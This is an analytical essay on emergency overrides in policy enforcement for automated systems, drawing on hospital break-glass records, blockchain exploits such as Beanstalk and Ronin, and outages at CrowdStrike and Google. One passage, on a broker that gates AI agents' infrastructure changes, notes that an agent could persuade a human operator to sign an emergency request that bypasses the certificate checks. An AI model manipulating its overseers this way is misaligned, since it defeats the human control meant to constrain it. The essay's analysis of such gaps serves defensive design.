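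The argument still works in a narrower form. One signer could lower a limit for a few hours if the base policy lists actions that a single signer may never block, such as freezing accounts or making urgent medical payments. The enforcement point can automatically check that an override respects this list when the override only lowers a number. It cannot easily check arbitrary code, so more complicated overrides should need three signatures.

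The short duration matters because cancelling a tightening override loosens the rules in force. If loosening takes three signatures, one person's mistake stands until three colleagues agree to cancel it or it expires. The bank also has to stop the same signer from immediately signing another override.

### Exceptions in Policy Cards

Mavračić's file format includes exceptions to the rules, each with a named approver, a justification and a limited period of validity. These cover several of the fields in the fraud override, but the details are incomplete.

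The period must be a whole number followed by m, h, d or y, such as 12h for twelve hours. This format guarantees a duration but sets no maximum, so 99y is valid. A duration also needs a starting point. In the paper, a registry records when each approved exception expires, which fixes the end as long as nobody can restart the period by registering the same exception again.

The triage policy contains a 12-hour exception for remote clinics. The evidence for it must include a two-person approval ID and a callback reference. This is a sensible design for a clinic with few staff, because it requires a second opinion and has a firm end. But the paper does not specify which rule the exception overrides. The clinic might be allowed to proceed without a patient's vital signs, or to accept a lower-confidence recommendation from the assistant. These carry different risks, and the two approvers would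 need to know which one they were accepting.

An identifier does not prove that two people approved an override. Mavračić leaves cryptographic mechanisms to future work and discusses only encrypted policies and proofs that show an agent followed its rules without revealing the underlying data. The registry's hash does not identify the approver either, so someone who can write to both the file and the registry could invent an approver. The payments policy treats an override without two-person approval as a critical failure that triggers an immediate review, but a reviewer would need evidence from outside the file to detect a false approval.

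### An emergency path outside the proof

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, use signatures much more extensively. Their system controls AI agents that change cloud infrastructure, for example by opening a port in a firewall. An admission service examines each proposed change and signs a certificate for it. The broker, which holds the credentials that agents lack, then checks that:

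- the signature is valid and the request matches the certificate;
- the certificate is still within its validity period, and nobody has revoked it or used it before;
- the policy has not changed since the approval, and the infrastructure has not changed by more than the permitted amount;
- the cloud platform or the broker's own proxy can enforce the certificate's limits.

If every check passes, the broker obtains short-lived credentials and makes the change. The central theorem is that an untrusted agent cannot change the production system without a certificate that meets these conditions. In tests of nine kinds of attack or fault, with 1,000 cases each, the broker let no unsafe change through.

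The theorem does not cover the emergency path, which is for human operators. A certified operator signs an emergency request, and the broker carries it out if the signature is valid and a separate emergency policy permits the change. Each use raises an alert and leaves a permanent record. He and Yu argue that this exclusion does not weaken the theorem, because the agents do not have the operators' credentials. They are right, and a proof that such requests were wise would have to assume that the operators have good judgement.

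But the exclusion leaves a considerable gap. He and Yu list administrators as untrusted because administrators might attempt malicious emergency overrides, yet the theorem does not protect against such overrides. An agent without the operators' credentials can also send an operator a convincing message about an outage. If the operator signs, the change goes through without an ordinary certificate.

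The emergency path also matters most when other parts of the system fail. If the broker loses contact with the service that reports revocations, it rejects all agents' requests once its stored information is more than five seconds old. Staff who need to change something during the outage must then use the emergency path, which neither the proof nor any of the nine tests covers. The paper also does not specify how many operators must sign, whether a request expires or whether someone can reuse it.

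The broker could apply most of its existing checks to emergency requests, so He and Yu could prove that a request never exceeds its scope, works only once and cannot start after it expires. They did not have to prove that the operator was right to sign the request.

Even then, the expiry would not be exact. In He and Yu's prototype, Amazon's cloud service issues credentials that last at least 15 minutes. If the broker obtained one just before an override expired at 10:00, the credential could remain valid until almost 10:15. The prototype limits the damage by tying each credential to a particular action and resource, but the bank should still add those 15 minutes to the override's possible duration.

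### How often clinicians break the glass

Hospitals have used emergency exceptions for decades. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) analysed access logs from a hospital that used exceptions extensively in its electronic patient record system. So many staff used the exceptions, and so often, that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered them exceptional.

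A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives figures from a Norwegian study that may be the same one. In that study, 12,298 staff, about 45% of the system's users, had authorised themselves to open patient records, and they had opened about half of 100,000 records this way. These second-hand figures measure how widespread the practice was, but not how often each person did it.

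One likely cause of routine overrides is that the ordinary rules do not fit the work. Malin, Nyemba and Paulett (2011) note in *Learning Relational Policies from Electronic Health Record Access Logs* that writing hospital access rules by hand is laborious and error-prone, and often gives some staff too much access and others too little. A nurse who is blocked several times a shift will soon use the override routinely.

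Frequent use also undermines the later review that is supposed to justify break-glass access. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* simulated a fictional hospital system and found that staff at a large hospital could not feasibly check every exception in the logs, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, found that four hospital trusts had no systematic checks on employees' access to patient records. At two of them, employees had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords, which causes access to be logged under the wrong person's name.

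Australia's national health record system, My Health Record, had a much lower rate of emergency access. *Implementation of the My Health Record System*, a 2019 report by the Australian National Audit Office, found that monthly uses of emergency access rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. The March figure was only about 0.1% of all accesses, and the system grew during that period because Australians began to receive a record unless they opted out.

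The difference is probably due largely to the ordinary rules. By default, any registered provider involved in a patient's care could open the record, and patients had set an access code on only 0.1% of records, so clinicians seldom had anything to override. Only 8.2% of the emergency uses involved a record with extra access controls. In the rest, staff declared an emergency to open a record that had no such controls, which ANAO took as a sign that they needed more training.

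The follow-up was weak even with so few uses. The agency that runs the system asked providers to explain every use. Some never replied, and some replies indicated possible breaches of the law, but the agency had reported none of these cases to the privacy regulator. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *Appendix A Implementation scope for ANAO recommendations* (2020) acknowledges that the agency had taken no further steps to deal with possible privacy breaches from incorrect use.

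The regulator later surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies that, according to the agency's logs, had used emergency access in 2022. OAIC's *Handling of personal information* (2024) reports that 145 of the 222 that answered the question believed they had not used it. Only 37 gave the correct number of uses. Fewer than 13% of respondents reviewed their access logs, and almost half of the 89 with a written policy on recording emergency access kept no such records. Some 65 gave the patient's consent as a reason for using emergency access, although the law allows it for a threat to an individual only when consent is unreasonable or impracticable to obtain.

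*Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on automated dispensing cabinets, describes nurses also frequently using the override function when nothing is urgent, which skips the pharmacist's check. The reasons include queues at the cabinet and confusion about which overrides the rules permit. One proposed remedy is to make overrides depend on the clinical reason, which would also help administrators find and fix the underlying problem.

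The evidence only partly applies to machine policies. A clinician has to act each time they use an override, so the uses can be counted from the log. Once the bank has signed an override that loosens the rules, the agent can use it thousands of times without further human action. The bank can get a comparable count by also running every payment through the base policy and recording where the results differ. If the override changes the result for a third of all payments week after week, the base policy probably needs revising, while an override that changes almost none can be cancelled.

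## Who may declare an emergency, and how quickly

Somebody has to declare an emergency before the bank can sign an emergency override. Letting one person decide allows the bank to react quickly but makes it depend on that person's judgement and honesty. Requiring a vote by a large committee prevents any single member from misusing the power, but the fraud continues until the vote is over.

The most detailed figures on this tradeoff come from blockchain protocols, here meaning financial programs that run on a blockchain and hold users' money. Thefts from them are frequent, and the blockchain records the time of each payment. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) classifies the emergency powers that these protocols use, proposes a formula for comparing them, and assesses the formula against 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

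### Scope and authority

Elem and Talmon classify each power by its scope, meaning how much it affects, and by its authority, meaning who can trigger it. They distinguish five levels of scope:

| Scope | What the intervention affects | Blockchain example | Equivalent at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Every program on a blockchain | BNB Chain stopped producing blocks, October 2022 | Stopping all automated systems |
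| Asset | One token, wherever people hold it | A board halted outflows of several tokens from the Gnosis bridge, November 2025 | Stopping payments in one currency |
| Protocol | One whole program | A council paused Radiant Capital on three blockchains, October 2024 | Stopping the payments agent |
| Module | One function of a program | Rari paused borrowing, April 2022 | Lowering the limit for recent payees |
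| Account | Particular addresses | Flow restricted 1,060 addresses, December 2025 | Blocking one payee |

A broad intervention harms people who have nothing to do with the incident. When BNB Chain stopped, every unrelated payment on it stopped too. A narrow intervention spares these people but is easier to evade. After a theft in November 2025, Sonic Labs froze the suspected attacker's addresses within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the attacker used signed permits to move money through an address that was not frozen, and 78.5% of the funds disappeared. Blocking one payee at the bank fails in the same way if the fraudster has a second account.

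There are three kinds of authority:

- A signer set is a fixed group of keyholders. One of them, or a set number of them, can act.
- A delegated body is a council or committee with limited emergency powers, often with a written mandate and a duty to report afterwards.
- A governance process is a formal vote, or broad agreement among the people who own or run the system.

At the bank, these could be a duty officer with an emergency key, a fraud committee, and a vote of the full board. The categories can overlap, because a council also acts by signing with keys. When the exchange Bybit listed VeChain among blockchains with hidden freezing powers, VeChain replied that its users had authorised the blocklist in a 2019 vote. Bybit and VeChain disagreed only about whose power it was, since its scope was the same on either account.

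### The cost of waiting and the cost of power

The formula gives the expected cost of an emergency arrangement m over some period, such as a year:

cost(m) = C(m) + Σ Pr[h] × (T(m) × D(h) + B(m)), summed over all types of incident h

The terms are:

- C(m), the standing cost of centralisation, which is the cost of having the power even if nobody ever uses it. For example, customers may trust the system less.
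- Pr[h], the probability that an incident of type h happens during the period.
- T(m), the time that the arrangement takes to contain an incident.
- D(h), the damage that the incident does per unit of time until then.
- B(m), the disruption to uninvolved users when somebody uses the power.

The designer picks the arrangement with the lowest total. Elem and Talmon allow "no incident" as one of the types, but the designer should leave it out of the total, which would otherwise include the disruption from an intervention that never happened.

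They count the disruption from a pause, B(m), only once, regardless of T(m), the wait before the pause. They argue that if B(m) grew with T(m), a three-day vote would look 144 times as disruptive as a 30-minute decision, even though both lead to the same pause. They are right, but the formula has no term for how long the pause lasts. This matters at a bank, where an hour without payments is a nuisance but three days can leave people without their wages.

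Suppose the bank faces a 10% chance this year of an incident that costs 1 million per hour. With a response time of 30 minutes, the expected loss before containment is 0.10 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 50,000. The other two follow in the same way:

| Who decides | Time to containment | Expected loss before containment |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officer with a key | 30 minutes | 50,000 |
| Fraud committee | 75 minutes | 125,000 |
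| Full vote | 72 hours | 7,200,000 |

If the officer, the committee and the vote would all cause the same disruption, the officer is the cheapest choice unless the standing cost of trusting one person is more than 75,000 a year above the committee's. The vote is cheaper than the committee only if the committee's standing cost is at least 7,075,000 a year above the vote's, and cheaper than the officer only if the officer's is at least 7,150,000 a year above it.

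The risk of key theft can easily create a difference of 75,000. If a thief has a 0.05 chance a year of obtaining a single key, as assumed in the section on keys, the chance of defeating a 3-of-5 rule is 0.0012. If a thief with the emergency power could do 2 million of damage, theft adds an expected 100,000 a year to the officer's total and 2,400 to the committee's. The totals become 150,000 and 127,400, so the committee is the better choice. The two break even when a thief could do about 1.5 million of damage.

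Losses would have to continue at the same rate for three days to produce the difference of 7 million, which seems too large for standing costs to offset. If only 3 million is exposed, the fraudsters take all of it in three hours, and the expected loss under a full vote is 300,000. A gap of 175,000 in standing costs would then be enough to favour the vote over the committee. The ranking therefore depends at least as much on how much money the system can lose as on how quickly people respond.

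Elem and Talmon estimate the standing cost for a blockchain protocol as

market value × discount rate × (1 − s),

where the discount rate is the share of value lost because the power exists, and s is the community's average attitude to emergency powers, from −1 to 1. For a protocol worth 100 million with a discount rate of 1%, the cost is 800,000 if s is 0.2 and 1.2 million if s is −0.2. To measure attitudes, they ran 271 forum and Twitter posts through a program that scores the tone of words, and got an average of 0.028, close to neutral. They say this validates the formula, but they did not compare the scores with any change in a protocol's value, so it shows only that opinions differ. Elsewhere they advise treating both C(m) and B(m) as aids to thinking, because designers can't estimate them with much confidence. A bank has no market price for its payments agent's trustworthiness anyway,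 and would do better to estimate the cost of misuse directly, as above.

### What 705 incidents show

Elem and Talmon judge that emergency powers could have applied in 601 of the 705 incidents. They exclude ten collapses of whole business models, such as that of the exchange FTX, and 94 other cases, including phishing and frauds by a project's own founders. Somebody intervened in 130 cases. Elem and Talmon studied 52 interventions closely, choosing ones where they could verify the timing, the outcome and who acted.

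| Authority | Cases studied | Median time to containment | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer set | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated body | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Governance process | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

As expected, the times are longer when more people must be gathered. They are measured from the first credible alert, so they exclude any period before the attack is noticed. The 2022 theft from the Ronin bridge went unnoticed for six days, and a keyholder who could act within 30 minutes of an alert would not have shortened that delay.

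Voting is slow, and its success rate of 87.8% appears to be the highest partly because it includes money that was frozen before the vote. The rate is the average of just five scores: 100, 100, 100, 73 and 66. The 73 is for the theft of $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, in May 2025. The validators, who run the blockchain's computers, first froze $162 million, about 74% of the stolen money, by refusing to process the thief's transactions. A later vote, with 90.9% of the voting power in favour, authorised the return of the money the validators had already secured. A freeze also came before the vote in one of the cases that scored 100, the recovery of $9.4 million on Gnosis Chain.

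The groups also had different tasks. Keyholders mostly tried to stop thefts in progress, when much of the money may already have gone. Voters mostly decided what to do with money that was no longer moving, so a slow process did little harm. A protocol that had only a vote and lost everything within minutes usually had nothing left to vote on, so the case does not count as an intervention by vote. Euler Finance, for example, had no immediate override and lost $197 million in March 2023. It recovered the money by negotiating with the thief, so Elem and Talmon leave it out of the group.

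They acknowledge most of these limits for the votes, but they still call delegated bodies the "sweet spot", partly because of the 54.4%. That figure is weak evidence because it comes from nine cases and isn't adjusted for how far each theft had gone when the body acted. The formula gives a better argument for a committee, which is that it adds perhaps 45 minutes and makes misuse much harder.

The data give little reason to prefer broad powers. Narrow interventions, on accounts or modules, had an average success of 43.5% and a median of 25.8%. Broad interventions, on whole protocols or networks, had an average of 40.4% and a median of 10.0%. The median time was 90 minutes for narrow interventions and 114 for broad ones. Elem and Talmon did not measure how many uninvolved people each intervention affected, but a narrower power seems a safe default when it works at least as well.

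Losses were also very uneven, with fewer than 50 incidents making up about 80% of the total. A bank whose fraud losses follow a similar pattern should judge its emergency arrangements by how they would handle the worst day in ten years, since it can learn little about them from an ordinary month.

Some attacks are too fast for any of the three authorities. Elem and Talmon recommend the quickest authorities against attacks that finish in a single blockchain transaction, but a transaction takes seconds and the median keyholder needed half an hour. Only an automatic check can stop such an attack. They describe one called the Phylax Credible Layer, which simulates each transaction before it takes effect and drops any that would break a rule the protocol has set, such as that a healthy loan cannot fail in one step. An enforcement point does something close to this for every payment, which leaves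 emergency overrides for cases the base policy failed to foresee.

A system can also have more than one emergency authority. Liqwid, a lending protocol, gave its core team a switch that needs only one signature and can stop its markets within 5 to 15 minutes when price data fail. It also has a slower emergency group, in which four members must sign.

### Compound's week-long delay

Compound, a lending protocol on Ethereum, shows how a delay that protects users can also prevent administrators from helping them quickly. Until 2019, its administrators could change the program immediately. OpenZeppelin (2019), a security firm, audited a new design in which every change had to be public for at least two days before it took effect. This gave users time to withdraw their money if they disliked a change or if a thief had stolen the administrators' keys. But administrators could no longer shut down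 a faulty function quickly.

The new design therefore included a pause guardian, who can immediately stop deposits, borrowing, transfers and liquidations (forced sales of a borrower's collateral). The guardian cannot stop users from withdrawing money or repaying loans. Compound's developers also removed the guardian's power to lift a pause, so restarting a function takes longer than stopping it. Even this limited power can be abused. OpenZeppelin pointed out that a dishonest guardian with risky loans could pause liquidations to avoid losing their own collateral.

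Holders of Compound's token, COMP, vote on changes to the program. In April 2021 they approved Tally's *Governance Analysis Period* (2021), a proposal that added two days of review before each vote so that people could look for errors. According to Compound's documentation, any change now takes at least a week, with two days of review, three days of voting and two days of waiting.

On 29 September 2021, a change to how Compound distributes COMP rewards took effect. It had passed by 729,781 votes to none, and neither reviewers nor voters had found a bug that let some users claim far more than they were due. Within hours, users had claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*.

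The pause guardian could not stop the claims, because claiming rewards was not one of the four functions it could pause. Compound's team removed the claim button from its website, but users could still send claims directly to the program. During the wait, more COMP flowed into the faulty contract from a reserve, and users took some of that too.

A community member proposed switching off the rewards within hours of the discovery. Voters approved the proposal, but he cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other services that claim COMP automatically (Compound, 2021). A repair without that side effect took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug. By mid-October, users had returned about 163,000 COMP but still held roughly 200,000 they should not have received. Tally estimated the loss at around $60 million.

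Tally's analysis attributes much of the difficulty to the seven-day process, and suggests either a small group that can bypass it or a faster vote with a higher threshold. But the guardian's limited powers were as much of a problem as the delay. Compound's guardian could already act at once, and a fifth function on its list would have stopped the claims without letting anyone write new rules. The guardian would still have had to decide whether to break the other services, which is hard to decide in an hour, though probably easier when $50 million has just been lost.

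Researchers disagree about whether Compound's lack of special powers was a defect. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) scores organisations run by token votes, and gives Compound 5 out of 5 for crisis management because no insider could do more than change the website. The score is fair for decentralisation, but it measures only one of the costs in the formula. Compound has since moved towards more central control. A later proposal on Tally's site gives a group of keyholders the power to cancel proposals until 12 September 2026.

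### Beanstalk's captured emergency route

Tally's suggestions included a faster vote with a higher threshold. The Beanstalk protocol had such an emergency route, meant for urgent fixes, which let holders of two-thirds of the votes carry out a proposal after 24 hours.

On 17 April 2022, an attacker used this route to rob the protocol. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains that the attacker waited until the 24 hours were over and then took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same transaction. The attacker used the money to gain about 80% of the votes, carried out the proposal, took the protocol's funds and repaid the loan. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on such organisations, puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

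The emergency route had two safeguards, and both worked as written. The 24-hour wait gave other users time to object, but the attacker needed no votes until it was over, so there was no sign of a majority forming. The two-thirds threshold was meant to show that most owners agreed, but new tokens carried votes immediately, so the attacker could meet it by controlling two-thirds of the votes for a few seconds.

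Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) describes how the developers used their own power to switch off voting and pause the protocol after the theft. Later rules, which Goverland reproduces, keep the two-thirds threshold and the 24-hour wait but let a group of keyholders carry out the result. The keyholders must follow the vote unless someone has compromised the distribution of voting power, for instance with a flash loan. This seems a good division of labour, because the keyholders can refuse only on that one narrow ground.

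Compound's slower rules would have blocked a flash loan, which lasts for only one transaction, because they record each holder's votes before voting begins. They do not stop someone who can keep borrowed tokens for a week. According to *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), a large investor known as Humpy was behind a July 2024 proposal to move 499,000 COMP into a contract outside the community's control. The addresses involved had previously held only 853 COMP between them and had never voted at Compound. Humpy borrowed 118,089 COMP from Compound itself, and far more came through exchanges. Nobody at Compound could veto the proposal.

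Although nobody can rent a bank's signing keys on a market for a few seconds, an administrator who can edit the list of signers could add three accounts, declare an emergency with them and remove them a minute later. To prevent this, the enforcement point should count only signers who were already on the list some days before the emergency, and reject any emergency override that changes the list. An emergency power that can only lower limits or pause functions is much less useful to an attacker than Beanstalk's emergency route, which could carry out almost anything an ordinary proposal could.

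### When the fast update is the emergency

The damage at Compound and Beanstalk came from changes that were wrong or malicious. A well-meant update from authorized people can do as much harm if it reaches every machine at once.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. It updates the program in stages, first on its own machines, then with early adopters and then with everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The program also reads detection rules, which are data, much like a policy. CrowdStrike used to send these to all customers at once because the rules had to keep up with new attacks.

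CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of rule with 21 fields, for which the program supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July 2024 the company released a rule that required a specific match in that field. The program read past the end of its list of values and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the rule because it was written to expect 21 values.

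According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the file crashed Windows machines around the world, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number to be back online. Signatures could not have prevented this, because the file came from CrowdStrike and nobody had altered it.

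Google Cloud had a similar failure on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's reprint of Google's full incident report, traces it to the system that checks whether each request is within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google had added new code to this system and rolled it out region by region. The rollout did not expose the fault, because the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present. Two weeks later, a policy of that kind was inserted with blank fields, and Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. The code could not handle the blanks, so the system crashed in every region and crashed again each time it restarted. In its first report, Google (2025) described the change as an invalid automated quota update.

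Google's emergency response was good. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The developers had already built a switch that turned off only the faulty part. It was ready to deploy after about 25 minutes and in force everywhere after 40. Under Elem and Talmon's classification, this was a module-scope power held by a few keyholders, and the time is close to their median. Recovery still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one large region, where restarting programs overloaded the database. The outage also took down Google's status page, so customers waited about an hour for an explanation.

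At both companies, engineers had tested the program in stages and then sent it untested data. The same mistake is easy to make at an enforcement point, because its policy changes often but its code rarely does. An emergency override is the most dangerous update in this respect, because people write it in a hurry and want it everywhere immediately.

### How much a staged rollout costs in an emergency

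In a staged rollout, an update goes first to a small group of machines, called a canary group, and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike now does this for detection rules, with a waiting period after each stage. Google promised to roll out policy data gradually.

A canary group would almost certainly have revealed both faults. The CrowdStrike rule crashed a machine the next time Windows sent the program a common type of notification, and Google's engineers were responding two minutes into the outage. If Google had released the policy in one region first, the crash would have stayed there.

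In an emergency, the machines that are still waiting for the update remain unprotected. Suppose the bank has 1,000 enforcement points that handle equal shares of its payments, and a fraud is costing it 1 million per hour. A five-minute trial on 1% of them leaves the other 99% exposed for five minutes:

0.99 × (5 ÷ 60) × 1,000,000 = 82,500.

A longer rollout, with 15 minutes at 1% and another 15 at 10%, leaves 472,500 decisions to be made under the old policy. A full day at 1%, which might be sensible for a routine update, leaves nearly 24 million.

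Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on how often emergency overrides are faulty. If a bad override costs 20 million when it reaches every machine and 200,000 when the bank stops it at 1% of them, catching one saves 19.8 million. The five-minute trial then pays for itself if more than about one override in 240 has a fault that shows up within that time. For the half-hour rollout, the threshold is about one in 42. These figures are invented, but they suggest that an organisation should rarely skip a very short trial and should greatly shorten its usual waiting periods.

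A short trial catches crashes and little else. If the agent makes 60,000 payments an hour, 1% of the enforcement points handle about 50 payments in five minutes. Suppose the override wrongly blocks one payment in 1,000. The chance that the trial includes any of these errors is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. A decision diff, like the one in the section on keys, finds such errors faster because it covers millions of past payments, and it doesn't expose customers to them.

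Fraudsters may also adapt during the rollout. If they notice that only some terminals refuse payments of 900, they will move to the others, and the expected saving from the early stages will disappear. A bank with a single enforcement point has no small group to start with, so it would need to run a second copy with the new policy and send it a small share of the payments. Compound could not have staged its change this way without further work, because all its users relied on one program.

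CrowdStrike now lets customers decide where and when new detection rules take effect. A hospital can let other organisations test each rule first, but this leaves its own machines open to new attacks for longer. If every customer waits, nobody finds faults early.

The bank can avoid much of this delay by preparing overrides in advance, as Google did with its switch. It could write overrides for the most likely emergencies, such as a lower limit for recent payees or a full stop on payments abroad, and roll them out slowly in an inactive state during a quiet month. It would also need to activate each one briefly on a few machines, because Google's faulty code had passed through a careful rollout without ever running. In an emergency, the signers would then approve only a short message that names the override and sets its start and expiry, and the enforcement points could all apply it at once.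 An unforeseen emergency would still need a new rule, and the five-minute trial is worth the delay in that case.

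## What happens when an emergency rule expires

At 10:00 on Tuesday, the bank's fraud override expires, and the enforcement point raises the limit for recent payees from 200 back to 2,000. This is useful if the fraud has stopped, because the signers might have forgotten to lift the override, but if the fraud is continuing, it reopens the route the thieves were using.

### The argument for automatic expiry

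The case for making emergency rules lapse by themselves has four premises:

1. Emergency authority tends to outlast the reason for it.
2. People neglect to withdraw it.
3. If the authority lapses by default, neglect does no harm, because it ends the authority instead of prolonging it.
4. The fallback state, meaning what the system does after the lapse, is safe.

Therefore emergency rules should expire automatically.

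The first two premises are plausible. People have to declare an emergency quickly, but withdrawing the override later is a chore with no deadline, and often nothing visibly goes wrong if they leave it in place.

The third premise is weaker than it looks. Expiry makes it harmless for signers to forget to withdraw an override that is no longer needed, but it also introduces the risk that they will forget to renew one that is still needed.

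Suppose the bank signs 100 overrides over several years. In 90 cases the emergency is over by the expiry date, and in the other ten it is not. Suppose also that signers forget to revoke or renew an override one time in five. If overrides stay in force until revoked, 18 will remain after they are no longer needed. If they expire unless renewed, two will lapse too early. Expiry is therefore better unless an early lapse does more than nine times as much harm as an override left in force too long.

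These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the fourth premise matters most. An early lapse does little harm if the fallback state is safe, so expiry is worth having even when signers often forget to renew. If the fallback state is dangerous, one missed renewal can do more harm than all the stale overrides together.

### The permission that Ronin forgot

The 2022 theft from the Ronin bridge shows how a missing expiry date can lead to losses. The bridge held money that people had moved from Ethereum to Ronin, a blockchain built by the game company Sky Mavis. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, and Sky Mavis controlled four of them.

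Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, traces the fifth signature to November 2021. Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy demand and asked Axie DAO, an organisation that controlled another validator, to help distribute free transactions. Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

In March 2022, attackers compromised a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems and took control of its four validators. They then used the leftover permission to get Axie DAO's signature through a server for free transactions. With five signatures, they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million of the dollar-backed token USDC, which Elem and Talmon value at $625 million in total.

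If the permission had expired after 30 days, it would have lapsed before the end of 2021, and the attackers would have been one signature short, though they might have found another way to get it. Letting it lapse would also have been safe, since nobody was using it any more. Ronin is therefore strong evidence for expiry when the need has passed, but it provides no evidence about what happens when a rule lapses while people still depend on it.

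Sky Mavis responded with several measures, including more validators, but its published list does not include end dates for temporary permissions. Adding validators can raise the number of signatures a thief needs, but the thief can still get one of them through a forgotten permission.

### Four fallback states

When an override expires and nothing has replaced it, the system can return to the base policy, stop, switch to a minimal policy that is stricter than the base policy, or keep applying the override and raise an alarm. The right choice depends on what the override was doing.

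The following three overrides expire while the problems they address continue. The first lets the payments agent send up to 500 without a risk score because the fraud model is down. The second lets a hospital's triage system rank patients without blood results because the laboratory's computers have failed. The third, an overlay on a traffic filter, blocks a type of request that attackers are using to steal data.

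| Fallback state | Payments agent | Triage system | Traffic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the base policy | Refers every payment, since none has a score | Leaves patients without results for clinicians to rank | Lets the attack resume |
| Stop everything | Sends and refers nothing | Ranks nobody | Shuts out the attackers and everyone else |
| Switch to a stricter minimum | Refers urgent payments and holds the rest | Flags signs of immediate danger but ranks nobody | Admits only known customers |
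| Carry on with an alarm | Keeps sending up to 500 without a score | Keeps ranking on incomplete data | Keeps the block |

For the payments agent, returning to the base policy works well if the bank has enough reviewers. If it has too few, the stricter minimum at least keeps hospital deposits from waiting behind magazine subscriptions. The bank also has to check how the enforcement point handles a missing score. If the failed fraud model leaves a zero, every payment passes the below-0.70 test. The agent can then send 2,000 without a real score, which makes the fallback state looser than the emergency rule it replaced.

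The triage system is harder to handle. Returning to the base policy works at noon, when several clinicians are free to rank patients themselves, but at 03:00, with one doctor on duty, a patient with chest pain may wait unranked. Keeping the override in force for another hour while an alarm wakes a senior clinician is probably safer, unless the missing results make the system badly wrong about some group of patients. The hospital should choose between these options before it signs the override, because nobody will have time to weigh them during the night shift.

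For the traffic filter, returning to the base policy is the worst of the four options because that policy contains the weakness the attackers are exploiting. An attacker who knows the expiry time only has to wait. Stopping everything protects the data but denies users the service, which may suit the attacker nearly as well. Keeping the block harms only the users it blocks by mistake.

The payments override loosens the base policy, so the main danger when it expires is delay. When the traffic filter's override expires, the filter lets through whatever the override was holding back, because that override tightens the base policy. Reverting to the base policy is therefore a reasonable default only when the override loosened it. A tightening override should include its own fallback state in a field that the signature covers.

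Keeping an expired override in force while raising an alarm largely defeats the purpose of an expiry date, because the override becomes permanent if nobody responds. A compromise is to keep the override in force for a short, fixed period and then switch to the stricter minimum. The next section discusses a proposal for jointly agreed rules on AI chips that also relies on a restrictive minimum.

### Balancer's closed pause window

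Balancer is an exchange made up of programs on several blockchains. Users deposit tokens in pools, and other people trade against those pools. A pause stops trading in a pool but lets depositors withdraw. Balancer's designers let keyholders pause a pool only during a fixed window, so that eventually nobody could interfere with it.

According to Balancer's 2024 proposal *BIP-585*, the pause window for version 5 composable stable pools lasted six months. It began when Balancer deployed the factory, the program that creates the pools, rather than when someone created a particular pool. Balancer deployed the version 5 factory in July 2023, so the window closed around January 2024. Nobody could ever pause a version 5 pool created after that. Version 6, from February 2024, has a four-year window.

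On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error in these pools. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), from OpenZeppelin, explain that the program multiplied each amount by an exchange rate and always rounded down. At a rate of about 1.058, 17 units should become 17.99, but the program recorded 17. The error is negligible for large amounts, so the attackers first reduced a pool's balances until the error was relatively large, and then repeated the trade many times.

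The attack mainly affected version 5 pools that were outside their pause window, according to SecurityWeek. On the day of the attack, Balancer said it had paused every pool it could (quoted in Payment Expert, 2025).

AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* summarises Balancer's later post-mortem and puts the exploit at $121.1 million and the amount that defenders protected or recovered at $45.7 million. Pausing version 6 pools accounts for $19.3 million of that, and large depositors then withdrew their money safely. Elem and Talmon, citing the same post-mortem, put the theft at $94.8 million, so the $121.1 million may include money that the thieves never got.

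The window was one of two differences between the versions. ForkLog reports that a system run by Hypernative, a security-monitoring company, suspended the version 6 pools automatically. Rekt's *Balancer* puts the pause about 20 minutes after the first alert. If the pause had depended on someone waking up and finding a key, version 6 might have lost much more. But the automatic pause also depended on the window, because Hypernative could pause only pools whose window was still open. BIP-585 had already pointed out this limit, and Hypernative (2025) asked for the authority to pause those pools in January 2025.

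A flaw let the attackers into the version 5 pools, so Elem and Talmon go too far when they write that the exploit succeeded because nobody could pause the pools any more. A pause would not have recovered anything taken in the first 20 minutes, but it would have limited later losses. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) concludes that the inability to pause made the damage worse and allowed copycat attacks.

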